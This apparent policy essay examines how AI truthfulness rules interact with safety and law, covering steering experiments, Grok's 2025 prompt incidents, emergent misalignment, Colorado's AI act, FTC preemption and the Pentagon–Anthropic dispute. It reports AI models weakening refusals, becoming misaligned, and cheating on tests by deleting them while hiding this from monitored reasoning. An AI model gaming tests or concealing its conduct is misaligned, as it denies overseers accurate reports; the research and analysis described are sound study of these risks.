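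The experiment covers only summaries of a document that the user supplies. A company could still slant its chatbot's own answers about immigration by choosing which facts the chatbot mentions, and a test of whether summaries are faithful would not detect that.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal does not remove knowledge from the model, as the survey experiment by Zahraei and colleagues illustrates. This is a problem for developers who release a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to stop refusing. Removing dangerous material from the data before training is more secure because it leaves less to recover.

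Removing dangerous material from a model's training data may work poorly against hacking, because a model that understands how programs work can often find out how to break them, even if it has read little about attacks. To remove most of a model's hacking ability, a developer might have to leave out so much about programming that the model would be much less useful. Removal should work better for knowledge that a model can't easily work out from other subjects, such as an unpublished detail of a particular weapon.

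Removing hazardous knowledge from a model also prevents some true answers, because a network administrator who asks how a known attack works needs the same facts as an attacker. If those facts are gone from the model, a different prompt won't bring them back. A developer can at least announce what it has left out, so customers who need it can choose another model.

### When more truthfulness weakens refusals

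Making a model more accurate can also make it less safe. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) made a small Llama model more truthful and found that it became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

They first trained a small add-on for Llama-3-8B on wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. This gave them a direction inside the model, meaning a pattern of internal activity, that made false answers more likely. They then pushed the model's activity the opposite way with increasing strength. After each push they measured its truthfulness on questions they had held back, and its rate of unsafe answers on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and StrongReject:

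| Strength of the push toward truthfulness | Truthfulness score | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered model) | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

A weak push had little effect on safety or truthfulness, and at the lowest strength the truthfulness score fell slightly. The strongest push raised truthfulness by 11.7 points and unsafe answers on AdvBench by 74 points. None of the strengths gave a large gain in truthfulness with only a small loss of safety.

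Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. Some heads seemed to contribute to both false answers and refusals, so weakening them reduced both. When the researchers disabled the 20 heads with the most overlap, the model gave unsafe answers much more often. Two existing methods for making models more truthful also increased unsafe answers, so the problem isn't limited to this add-on.

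A less interesting explanation for the worst results is that a strong push of almost any kind may disrupt what a model learned in post-training. A comparison with equally strong pushes in random directions would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

The altered model's truthfulness is also doubtful. The paper illustrates the trade-off with a question about whether Black people commit more crimes than white people. The original model refuses to answer. The altered model gives what the paper labels a "truthful response", listing crime rates for six groups and attributing them to the FBI. The rates per 100,000 people include 3,444.6, 5,444.6, 2,444.9 and 1,444.9. Real rates for separate groups are unlikely to share so many digits, so the model almost certainly invented these. In this example the altered model is more willing to answer, but its answer is probably less accurate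 than a refusal, which contains no false statistics.

The proposed remedy protects refusals while a developer trains the model for something else. The researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into simpler features, to find the features involved in refusing. At each step of training they then remove the part of the adjustment that would change those features:

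adjustment used = full adjustment − the part that affects refusal

They tested this by training the same Llama model on ordinary commonsense questions. With a standard method, unsafe answers on AdvBench rose from 0.77 to 2.88 percent. With the remedy, they fell to 0.58 percent. The model's average score on seven reasoning and language tests was 75.1 percent with the remedy, slightly below the standard method's 76.4 percent. The remedy also raised the model's score on a standard version of TruthfulQA from 34.8 to 36.5 percent.

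So a developer can make a model slightly more truthful without weakening its refusals. But the researchers didn't apply the remedy to the strong push that had caused the severe losses, so it is unclear whether the remedy would allow a large gain in truthfulness.

### Inherent conflicts and engineering faults

Better training can't remove all of the conflict, because a true answer can itself be dangerous. If a chatbot knows why an attempt to make a nerve agent failed, it can't tell everyone who asks and also keep the information from terrorists. This conflict affects few answers if the safety rule is as narrow as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

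Uncertainty about users also makes some mistakes unavoidable. Suppose a million people ask the same question about a toxic chemical and ten of them want to poison someone. If the ten write exactly what the others write, a chatbot that relies only on the text must either help all ten or refuse 999,990 harmless people. A developer can reduce the problem by checking who its users are, which takes away some of their privacy, or by giving answers that help with safe handling but not with poisoning.

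When a developer removes dangerous information from a model, defenders unavoidably lose any fact that is useful for both attack and defense. But if the developer removes a whole subject because its filter can't recognize the dangerous part, the loss of the rest is an engineering problem.

Most of the other failures look like engineering faults. A chatbot can explain how to stop a Python process without making anyone less safe. It can also faithfully report a document's false claim and add that the claim is false, as some models already do. The overlap between truthfulness and refusal in Llama seems to be an accident of how that model learned, although evidence that it can be fixed is still limited.

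Testing several models on the same harmless and harmful requests can often show a regulator whether refusals of harmless requests are necessary for safety or an engineering fault. If one model refuses fewer harmless requests than another and also gives dangerous help less often, the other model's developer can't reasonably claim that safety required the extra refusals.

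## Whether a truth-seeking chatbot is a safer one

Elon Musk has written that "rigorous adherence to truth is the only way to build safe AI", a line the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes in *Musk, Grok, and “rigorous adherence to truth”*. If Musk is right, a law requiring truthful answers is also a safety law, and training a chatbot to be tactful about politics could be dangerous. Experiments support part of his argument, but they also suggest that a model can be safer when it believes a falsehood than when it repeats one without believing it.

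### Musk's argument

Musk announced in April 2023 that he would build "TruthGPT", an AI that tries to understand the universe. His idea, as Fortune (2023) summarized it, was that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it. He gave a fuller version in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he made three separate claims:

- Making an AI say things it doesn't believe is dangerous. Musk said that this kind of political correctness could make an AI "go insane and do terrible things". His example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them know what it was. In Musk's reading, HAL concluded that it had to deliver them dead.
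- An AI must seek the truth to be good at science and engineering, because a rocket designed on false assumptions will blow up.
- An AI that wants to understand the universe will want humanity to survive, because people are more interesting than rocks. Killing everyone would make room for a few more robots but lose everything the AI could learn by watching humanity develop.

Researchers can test the first claim now by training models on false statements and measuring what else changes. The second claim is hard to dispute, but it has little to do with safety. Patel pointed out that Soviet and Nazi physicists also discovered new physics. Musk replied that scientists stuck in a system don't necessarily believe in it. That doesn't answer the objection, because a scientist who privately dislikes a regime can still build its rockets.

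Nobody can properly test the third claim yet, since it concerns an AI so powerful that humanity's survival depends on its goals, but there are good reasons to doubt it. Patel asked why such an AI wouldn't turn people into something it found more interesting. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, the blogger Scott Alexander was sympathetic to the plan because he found it creepy to program one culture's morality into an AI. But he thought that the plan wouldn't work and that a maximally curious AI wouldn't be safe for humanity anyway. It might, for instance, learn a lot from experiments that its human subjects would hate.

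Musk told Patel that these were "only probabilities", and that he didn't expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. The future he hopes for would count as a loss of control under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which defines the term as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

xAI doesn't rely on truth-seeking alone in practice either. Its framework describes the company's mission as "maximally truth-seeking" AI, and then lists training, system prompts and filters that make Grok refuse dangerous requests. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), one filter blocks almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. These are sensible precautions, but they work by withholding true answers.

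### What happened to Grok in 2025

Grok comes closest to a natural test of Musk's argument, because xAI built it to seek the truth and several people changed its instructions within a few months. In February 2025, users found a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI removed the line and that its chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI.

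Early on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt for the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI called the change unauthorized and said whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

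In July, xAI itself changed Grok's instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). It also told Grok to substantiate such claims and to assume that subjective views from the media were biased (Fortune, 2025). On July 8, Grok attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI blamed a different set of instructions. In Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company explains that a code update late on July 7 had accidentally brought back some outdated ones, which stayed live for 16 hours. They told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and said it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to eWeek. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI deleted the old code, restructured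 the system and published the new prompt.

Grok 4 launched the same week with another problem. It searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions, but not before answering an uncontroversial one about the best type of mango. Its system prompt didn't tell it to look up Musk's views. According to The Decoder, the most likely explanation, from the programmer Simon Willison, is that the model had inferred that Musk owned xAI. The company then added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to rely on the views of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of itself.

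The May episode seems to fit Musk's first claim, since Grok began behaving bizarrely after someone ordered it to push a political line, but it may simply have applied a badly written instruction to every conversation. The July episode looks like evidence against Musk, because Grok's worst posts came just after xAI had told it to worry less about political correctness. However, the order to match users' tone could explain those posts on its own. July does show that a developer can remove a chatbot's political caution without making it more truthful, since a chatbot that distrusts newspapers does not necessarily follow the evidence.

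Grok alone can't settle whether a truth-seeking chatbot is safer. xAI changed several instructions within days, and no unaltered copy of Grok answered the same posts for comparison. The public also depends largely on xAI's own account of what went wrong. The changes were to the system prompt, whereas Musk's argument is mostly about what training does to a model. The bad results may also have come from carelessness rather than from the goal of truth-seeking. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 without publicly disclosing any safety testing.

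### Training a model to say what it doesn't believe

Controlled experiments avoid most of these problems. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered "emergent misalignment", in which bad behavior learned in a narrow task spreads to a model's general behavior. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers about unrelated subjects. Later researchers got the same effect by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

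In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether false answers with no harmful content would have the same effect. They collected wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, and sorted them into five levels of wrongness. For one arithmetic problem with the answer 108, a mildly wrong solution gave 110 and a very wrong one gave 240. They then trained copies of the model Qwen3.6-27B on each level and asked the copies unrelated questions designed to reveal misalignment.

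Training on mildly wrong mathematics led to misaligned answers 4 percent of the time. With the most wrong mathematics, the rate was over 60 percent, and the model lost little of its general ability. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the answers, the more misaligned the training made it. "Belief" here is inferred from the model's internal activity and the probabilities it gives to different answers, and it can differ from what the model writes. After training, the models wrote wrong answers but still gave the right ones a higher probability on multiple-choice questions.

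This is good evidence for Musk's first claim, but the second half of the study complicates it. The researchers took 12 facts from recent news and trained the model to assert a false version of each. They generated the training answers in two ways:

- In the "instructed" version, they told the model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false.
- In the "immersive" version, they described a world in which the falsehood was true, including its consequences.

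They removed these instructions before training, so the models saw only questions and answers. Both methods produced models that stated the same falsehoods. But the immersive method led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and the models trained that way mostly came to believe the false version.

The harm seems to come mainly from the conflict between a model's statements and its beliefs. A developer who wanted a chatbot to spread a false story could reduce the danger by making the story more convincing to the model, but the chatbot's answers would be just as false. Musk's argument supports a rule against making models state things they disbelieve, which is different from a rule requiring accuracy.

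It is also unclear how much of this applies to political correctness. Developers often train chatbots to hedge or decline on political subjects, and many political questions are about values, so the model may have no true answer to contradict. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test training a model to withhold information or to give one-sided accounts of political disputes. They used only Qwen and Gemma models and one light training method. Their largest effects came from absurd answers that no sensible developer would use, such as one that put the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico.

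A developer could still cause milder misalignment by accident, because ordinary screening would probably miss the problem. A standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2 percent of any false-fact dataset. The researchers think standard tests can catch this kind of misalignment after training, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that other researchers have found several quick ways to reverse it. Prevention is harder. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models trained on different mixtures of text about AI all became misaligned after harmful training, including one trained on extra material about well-behaved AI.

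### Honesty about facts and about conduct

Safety researchers want honest models largely because they need to trust what a model reports about its own work. A developer can't check every line of code that an AI agent writes, so it relies partly on the agent's account of what it did. If that account is false, the developer may miss a failure or an attempt by the agent to escape control. In its framework, xAI also treats deception and sycophancy as behaviors that could contribute to loss of control.

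A model can be accurate about the world and dishonest about its conduct. Patel described a future model that designs a rocket engine too complex for engineers to check, and is rewarded for falsely saying it did the job properly. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier". Engineers will eventually learn whether the engine works, but they may not learn whether the model skipped a safety check or hid what it had changed. A model can also get the date of a battle wrong but honestly report which sources it failed to open. A regulator enforcing an accuracy rule would penalize that model and might never detect the dishonest one.

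Honesty does seem to go along with good behavior in general. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes what happened when researchers trained a Llama model on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 percent. Its score on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when it has a reason to lie, fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. The researchers then used two methods to push the model's internal activity toward honesty:

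| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty on MASK | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | 0.0% |
| After risky financial advice | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| Pushed toward honesty, first method | 79.4% | 24.2% |
| Pushed toward honesty, second method | 74.6% | 20.8% |

Both methods cut misaligned answers by 40 percent or more, which gives Musk's view some support. But the corrected models, though more honest than the original, still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time. Honesty evidently helps but isn't enough, and pushing a model toward truthfulness can even weaken its refusals, as happened with the smaller Llama model that Mahmoud and colleagues tested.

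In 2025 xAI's release standard for this kind of risk was a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, so a model could lie in 49 percent of the test's cases and still pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That is probably too dismissive, given the Llama results.

### How a penalty can hide cheating

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search that reasoning for signs of cheating. Suppose a model has to repair a program but could more easily delete the test that the program keeps failing. If its reasoning mentions a plan to delete the test, the developer can catch it. But if training penalizes the model for writing about such plans, the model can avoid the penalty either by repairing the program or by deleting the test without mentioning it.

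Google found evidence of the second response in a training run that had accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google avoids such penalties. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent during the run, while its use of words associated with cheating fell by 61 percent. The share of cheating that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was becoming more honest.

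The penalty probably caused the silence, because in a comparable run where the grading process couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning. The figures don't show that the penalty made the model cheat more, since cheating might have increased anyway. The run with the penalty was also small and didn't contribute to any released model. Google and Anthropic have both made this mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to similar pressure in about 8 percent of training episodes.

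### Where rules on answers carry the same risk

Google's accident is a weaker warning about rules on answers than it may seem. Written reasoning matters to developers as evidence of what a model is doing, but most users use a chatbot for its answers. If a neutrality rule leads a developer to train a chatbot until its answers about immigration are balanced, users get balanced answers, and what the model would otherwise have written matters much less.

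The danger is greater if regulators grade a model's reasoning as well as its answers. If an agency penalized political slant in the reasoning, developers would have a motive to train that slant out, and they could then lose evidence of both slant and cheating. Legislators can avoid this by applying content rules only to final answers.

An accuracy rule could also make chatbots less likely to admit failures. If a chatbot that writes "I couldn't open the second source" scores lower than one that guesses what the source says, developers will have a reason to train their chatbots to guess. The federal truth-seeking principle partly guards against this by requiring models to acknowledge uncertainty, but it doesn't mention honesty about their own conduct.

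A rule requiring chatbots to state an official falsehood would carry the risk that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found, at least if developers complied by retraining their models. Developers could instead comply without retraining, by using a filter or a system prompt. The study didn't test whether that would be safer, and the Grok episodes of 2025 show that a few lines in a system prompt can do a lot of damage.

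## Whether the same laws and agencies can serve both aims

The same few lines in a system prompt can cause a developer legal or contractual problems with several authorities at once. A state may ask whether the lines lead to discrimination, the FTC whether users know about them, and a federal buyer whether they slant the answers. A government can give all of this work to one body or divide it among several. Britain and the United States both started with institutes that covered safety fairly broadly, and both have since narrowed the institutes' scope.

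### What the institutes kept and dropped

When Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government promised the institute would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control of AI. On February 14, 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties with the government's defense scientists.

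Britain lost a public body that could look for bias in models before their release. Its equality and data-protection regulators can still act against discrimination, but they lack the institute's access to unreleased models. The institute didn't drop political topics entirely, and its researchers helped run the *Science* study of political persuasion by chatbots. This kind of work fits a security institute better than a test of neutrality would, because an agency can measure how strongly a chatbot persuades people without deciding which opinions are correct.

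When the American institute became CAISI in June 2025, it gave up its broad mandate on social harms to serve as the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. Its new role focused on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign models.

But political bias soon returned to the institute's work. Wired reported in March 2025 that the institute's partner researchers had received new instructions that omitted "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and called for work on reducing "ideological bias". That September, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that covered both security and politics. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives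 as the American models did.

One agency can therefore run both kinds of test. CAISI's work was unusually easy to defend politically, however, because it was looking for a foreign government's known talking points. If it tested American models for a slant toward Democrats or Republicans, a company whose model scored badly would probably accuse the agency of working for the president.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This would make the guide easier for the administration to defend, but companies would lose shared advice on harms that still get them sued. NIST could keep the general material on accuracy, since the guide treats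 a system's being "valid and reliable" as the basis for everything else.

Even a voluntary guide can have legal effects. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have given companies a defense if they followed the NIST framework, so a federal edit to the framework could have changed what counted as reasonable care in Colorado.

### What Colorado's revised act requires

That 2024 law required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Companies using the systems also had to write risk policies and assess each system's impact. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that legislators replaced the law weeks before it was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. The House passed the replacement 57 to 6 and the Senate gave it final approval 34 to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated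 Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, housing, finances, insurance, health care or essential government services. An output "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking applicants. From January 1, 2027, the main duties are:

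- Developers must tell their business customers what the technology is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, what its known limits are, and how a person should review its outputs.
- Businesses that use it must notify people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, they have 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played.
- That person can correct false personal data and ask for a human review, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the power to overrule the decision and may not simply defer to the machine.

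The right of correction resembles the GDPR's but is narrower, because it doesn't extend to opinions, predictions or scores.

The new act confirms that the state's existing anti-discrimination laws apply, but it creates no separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It divides liability between developer and user according to fault. A developer is liable under this provision only if the user used the technology in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. So if a landlord uses a chatbot to reject tenants and its developer never offered it for that purpose, the landlord is responsible for any discrimination.

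Most ordinary chatbot answers, such as an account of slavery or immigration, fall outside the act. It exempts technology that answers questions in natural language if nobody markets, configures or intends it for these important decisions and its acceptable-use policy prohibits using it for them.

The attorney general enforces the act and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of a full-time position for this in the first year, which won't pay for many investigations of large AI developers. Much also depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by January 1. The August draft of the rules would extend duties to "midstream" developers and define meaningful human review in more detail, according to Byte Back (2026).

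### The claim that federal law displaces it

The federal challenge began with Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025. It directed the FTC to explain when Section 5 preempts state laws that make companies alter "truthful outputs". According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, the order gave the FTC 90 days to do this. The FTC did not do so until July. The order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

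Federal law can displace state law even if Congress hasn't mentioned it. Courts call this implied preemption, and they find it when a company can't obey both laws, or when the state law gets in the way of what Congress wanted to achieve. The FTC accepts that the FTC Act contains no express preemption of state law, so it relies on an implied conflict:

1. Colorado can hold a developer liable when a customer's use of its model leads to discrimination, which puts pressure on the developer to alter the model's outputs.
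2. On the FTC's theory of deception, a developer that alters them without telling users violates Section 5.
3. A state can't make a company violate federal law, so Section 5 displaces the state law to the extent that the two conflict.

The argument's second step doesn't follow from its first. Colorado's act neither orders anyone to alter an output nor stops a developer from disclosing an alteration. Steptoe points out that, under the FTC's own proposal, a company can comply with both the state law and the FTC Act by telling users prominently and persistently that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of the accuracy they expect. The International Center for Law & Economics likewise concludes that state AI laws generally don't make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act.

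The FTC also lacks the power to settle the question itself. The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia cite a 1986 Supreme Court decision under which an agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it. They argue that only Congress or a court can declare state law preempted. *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (Jung, 2026) warned of the same problem five months before the proposal appeared.

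The FTC's better argument is probably that laws like Colorado's are an obstacle to Section 5. Arnold & Porter suggests the agency could argue that they make hidden distortion more likely, because they push developers toward changes that are hard to disclose fully. But states have enforced their own consumer-protection laws alongside Section 5 for decades, so a court would want good evidence that Colorado's law seriously interferes with it. The FTC's argument would also have to address the current law. Stateline reported that Colorado had already repealed the anti-discrimination provision the agency objected to, although the FTC maintains that the new version raises many of the same concerns.

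### Whether correcting for bias makes a model less accurate

The FTC assumes that preventing discrimination can reduce accuracy, while the State Attorneys General insist that it doesn't. Either can be right, depending on what the developer changes.

Suppose a hiring tool recommends 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's is a warning sign, and here the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. The developer might discover that the tool marks people down for career breaks, which don't predict job performance. If removing that factor raises the number of women recommended to 48, the ratio rises to four-fifths and the tool's predictions improve.

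The developer could also leave the faulty factor in place and add points to every woman's score until 48 qualify. This could make the tool less accurate, and since 1991 federal law has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests by race or sex. Disclosing the adjustment can solve the FTC's problem in this case but not the discrimination problem, because a rejected man who sued could use the disclosure as evidence.

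### The lawsuits so far

xAI's suit against Colorado's original law hasn't tested the FTC's theory. The Justice Department joined it in April 2026, arguing that the law compelled developers to discriminate in violation of the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) calls this the federal government's first move to invalidate a state AI law under the December order.

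On April 27 the court paused enforcement at the joint request of xAI and Colorado, without deciding who was right. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules, or replaces the law, to request an injunction again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) quotes wording that also ties the deadline to rules for any replacement law. The dispute could therefore resume in early 2027, over a much milder act. No court appears to have ruled on whether Section 5 displaces a state AI law.

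### Whether the argument reaches other safety laws

The State Attorneys General point out that refusing to explain how to make a weapon also alters a model's output, and so does refusing to produce child sexual abuse material. If pressure to alter outputs were enough for preemption, a state law that encouraged either refusal could be preempted.

California's SB 53 should be fairly safe from this argument. It doesn't prescribe answers, and it makes developers publish safety frameworks, which help users learn what each company is doing. A future law that required refusals would be more vulnerable to it, though a chatbot that openly declines a question hardly deceives the user. The FTC would have a stronger case if a company complied with such a law by having its chatbot give subtly wrong instructions and present them as its best effort. This might well stop some terrorists, but it would also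 mislead chemists who asked for legitimate reasons.

Child-safety laws have some political protection. The December order told officials to exempt them from a proposal for Congress to preempt state AI laws. That exemption did not extend to the task force's lawsuits or the FTC's statement.

A Minnesota case shows that the federal campaign already extends beyond bias. In July xAI sued over the state's ban on "nudification" technology, which adds realistic nudity to pictures of people. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The suit relies on the First Amendment, not on Section 5. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department supported xAI. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), the judge refused a preliminary injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and hadn't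 shown irreparable harm, and xAI appealed. The ruling therefore gives little indication of whether such bans are constitutional.

### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer covered by SB 53 sells the same model as a public chatbot, as a hiring tool for a Denver employer and as an assistant for a federal agency. The model does three things:

- It declines to explain why someone's attempt to grow a dangerous pathogen failed.
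- It ignores career breaks when it scores job applicants, because the developer found that they unfairly lowered women's scores.
- Asked whether the country should admit more immigrants, it sets out the main arguments and doesn't pick a side.

| | Pathogen question | Hiring score | Immigration question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's act | Not covered | Documents, notices and human review; possible liability for discrimination | Not covered |
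| FTC proposal | Little risk if the refusal is open | Risk if the change is hidden and buyers expect otherwise | Little risk unless there is hidden steering |
| Federal purchasing terms | Refusal policy goes to the agency | Must meet both Unbiased AI Principles | Must meet both Unbiased AI Principles |
| SB 53 | Developer must keep any promise in its framework | Not covered | Not covered |

The rules don't directly conflict over the pathogen question. SB 53 doesn't require a chatbot to refuse it, but a developer whose framework promises to block this kind of help must do so. Colorado's act doesn't cover biology questions. The federal truth-seeking principle probably allows a refusal too, since refusing gives no false answer. A biodefense agency that needs the information could negotiate for a version with fewer restrictions and tighter control over who uses it.

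The duties overlap most for the hiring score. The Colorado employer has to tell applicants that it uses the tool, and the developer has to give the employer documents about the tool's uses and limits. The developer could describe the change in those documents, which would also help with the FTC. That may not be enough, because according to Arnold & Porter, the proposal may require companies to notify the people they use the system on, such as employees. Adding a short explanation to the notice to applicants would be safer.

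Disclosure helps less with a federal sale, because it can satisfy the neutrality principle but not the truth-seeking one. If ignoring career breaks makes the scores more accurate, the developer can show the agency its test results, but if it makes them less accurate, disclosure doesn't correct the scores. An official could also object that any correction on behalf of women is "DEI", in which case the developer would want the tool's test results in writing.

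The developer should be able to satisfy all four sets of rules with the same answer to the immigration question. It could publish the system prompt that tells the model to present several views. The harder case would be an undisclosed instruction to avoid immigration because advertisers had complained. Under the FTC's proposal, the developer could keep that instruction but would have to tell users about it.

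So disclosure resolves most of these conflicts, though it requires many notices. It doesn't work when a rule requires a particular result, such as accurate scores or no discrimination, because a company that doesn't achieve the result breaks the rule even if it discloses the failure.

### Two federal plans from March 2026

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has tried to put both aims in one law. On March 18, 2026, she released a discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would require developers of frontier models to manage catastrophic risks, and would create an Energy Department program to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. It would also require independent audits of high-risk AI systems for discrimination based on political affiliation or viewpoint. The draft also covers children's safety, copyright, and replicas of people's voices and faces.

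Combining catastrophic-risk testing and political-bias audits in one bill has a political advantage, because senators who care mainly about "woke" chatbots might vote for the testing to get the audits. But a dispute over the audits could also block the testing. The two jobs would need different experts even if one law covered both. A biologist can judge whether a model gives useful help with a virus, but auditors of political bias would have to choose among tests that rank the same companies differently.

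Two days later the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommendations to Congress. It opposed creating a new federal AI regulator and recommended that existing agencies handle AI within their own fields. It also called on Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, but to leave in place the states' general laws on fraud and child protection. Such a law would probably displace much of SB 53. It could also undo part of Colorado's act, since the White House didn't want states to penalize developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

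The framework's proposals on neutrality would mostly restrict the government. Congress would bar federal agencies from pressuring AI companies to change content for partisan or ideological reasons, and would let Americans seek redress if agencies tried. This is hard to reconcile with the FTC's July proposal. The FTC can argue that it is removing ideology that companies or states have put in, but a company under investigation for how its chatbot discusses race would surely see this as pressure to change its content. Congress hadn't enacted either plan by early December.

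### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has also combined the two subjects, though its aim was to loosen a developer's safety limits. A January 2026 strategy memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for models free of ideological "tuning," a demand about what models say. It also called for contracts that allowed any lawful use, which concerns who decides what the military may do with the models.

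Anthropic had agreed to most military uses of Claude, which was already running on classified networks. It insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI wasn't yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved, and that it could assemble scattered, legally obtained data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The company saw itself as declining to sell Claude for uses it couldn't safely serve.

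The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, but that Congress and military commanders should set the limits, since a supplier of aircraft doesn't approve each mission. Officials also worried that a company able to update or restrict its model might interfere with the model during an operation. These are reasonable concerns for a buyer, especially one that depends on a single supplier.

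On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of a company's products in military contracts. The government had normally reserved such measures for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. The next day OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If so, the limits are unlikely to have been the government's only objection to Anthropic.

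The Pentagon used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results have differed:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March. In August the court found that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
- In Washington, a federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation. On September 25 it upheld that designation by 2 to 1, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

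On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Part of the difference may come from the wording of the statutes, since the one at issue in California refers to sabotage by an "adversary" and the other to sabotage by "any person".

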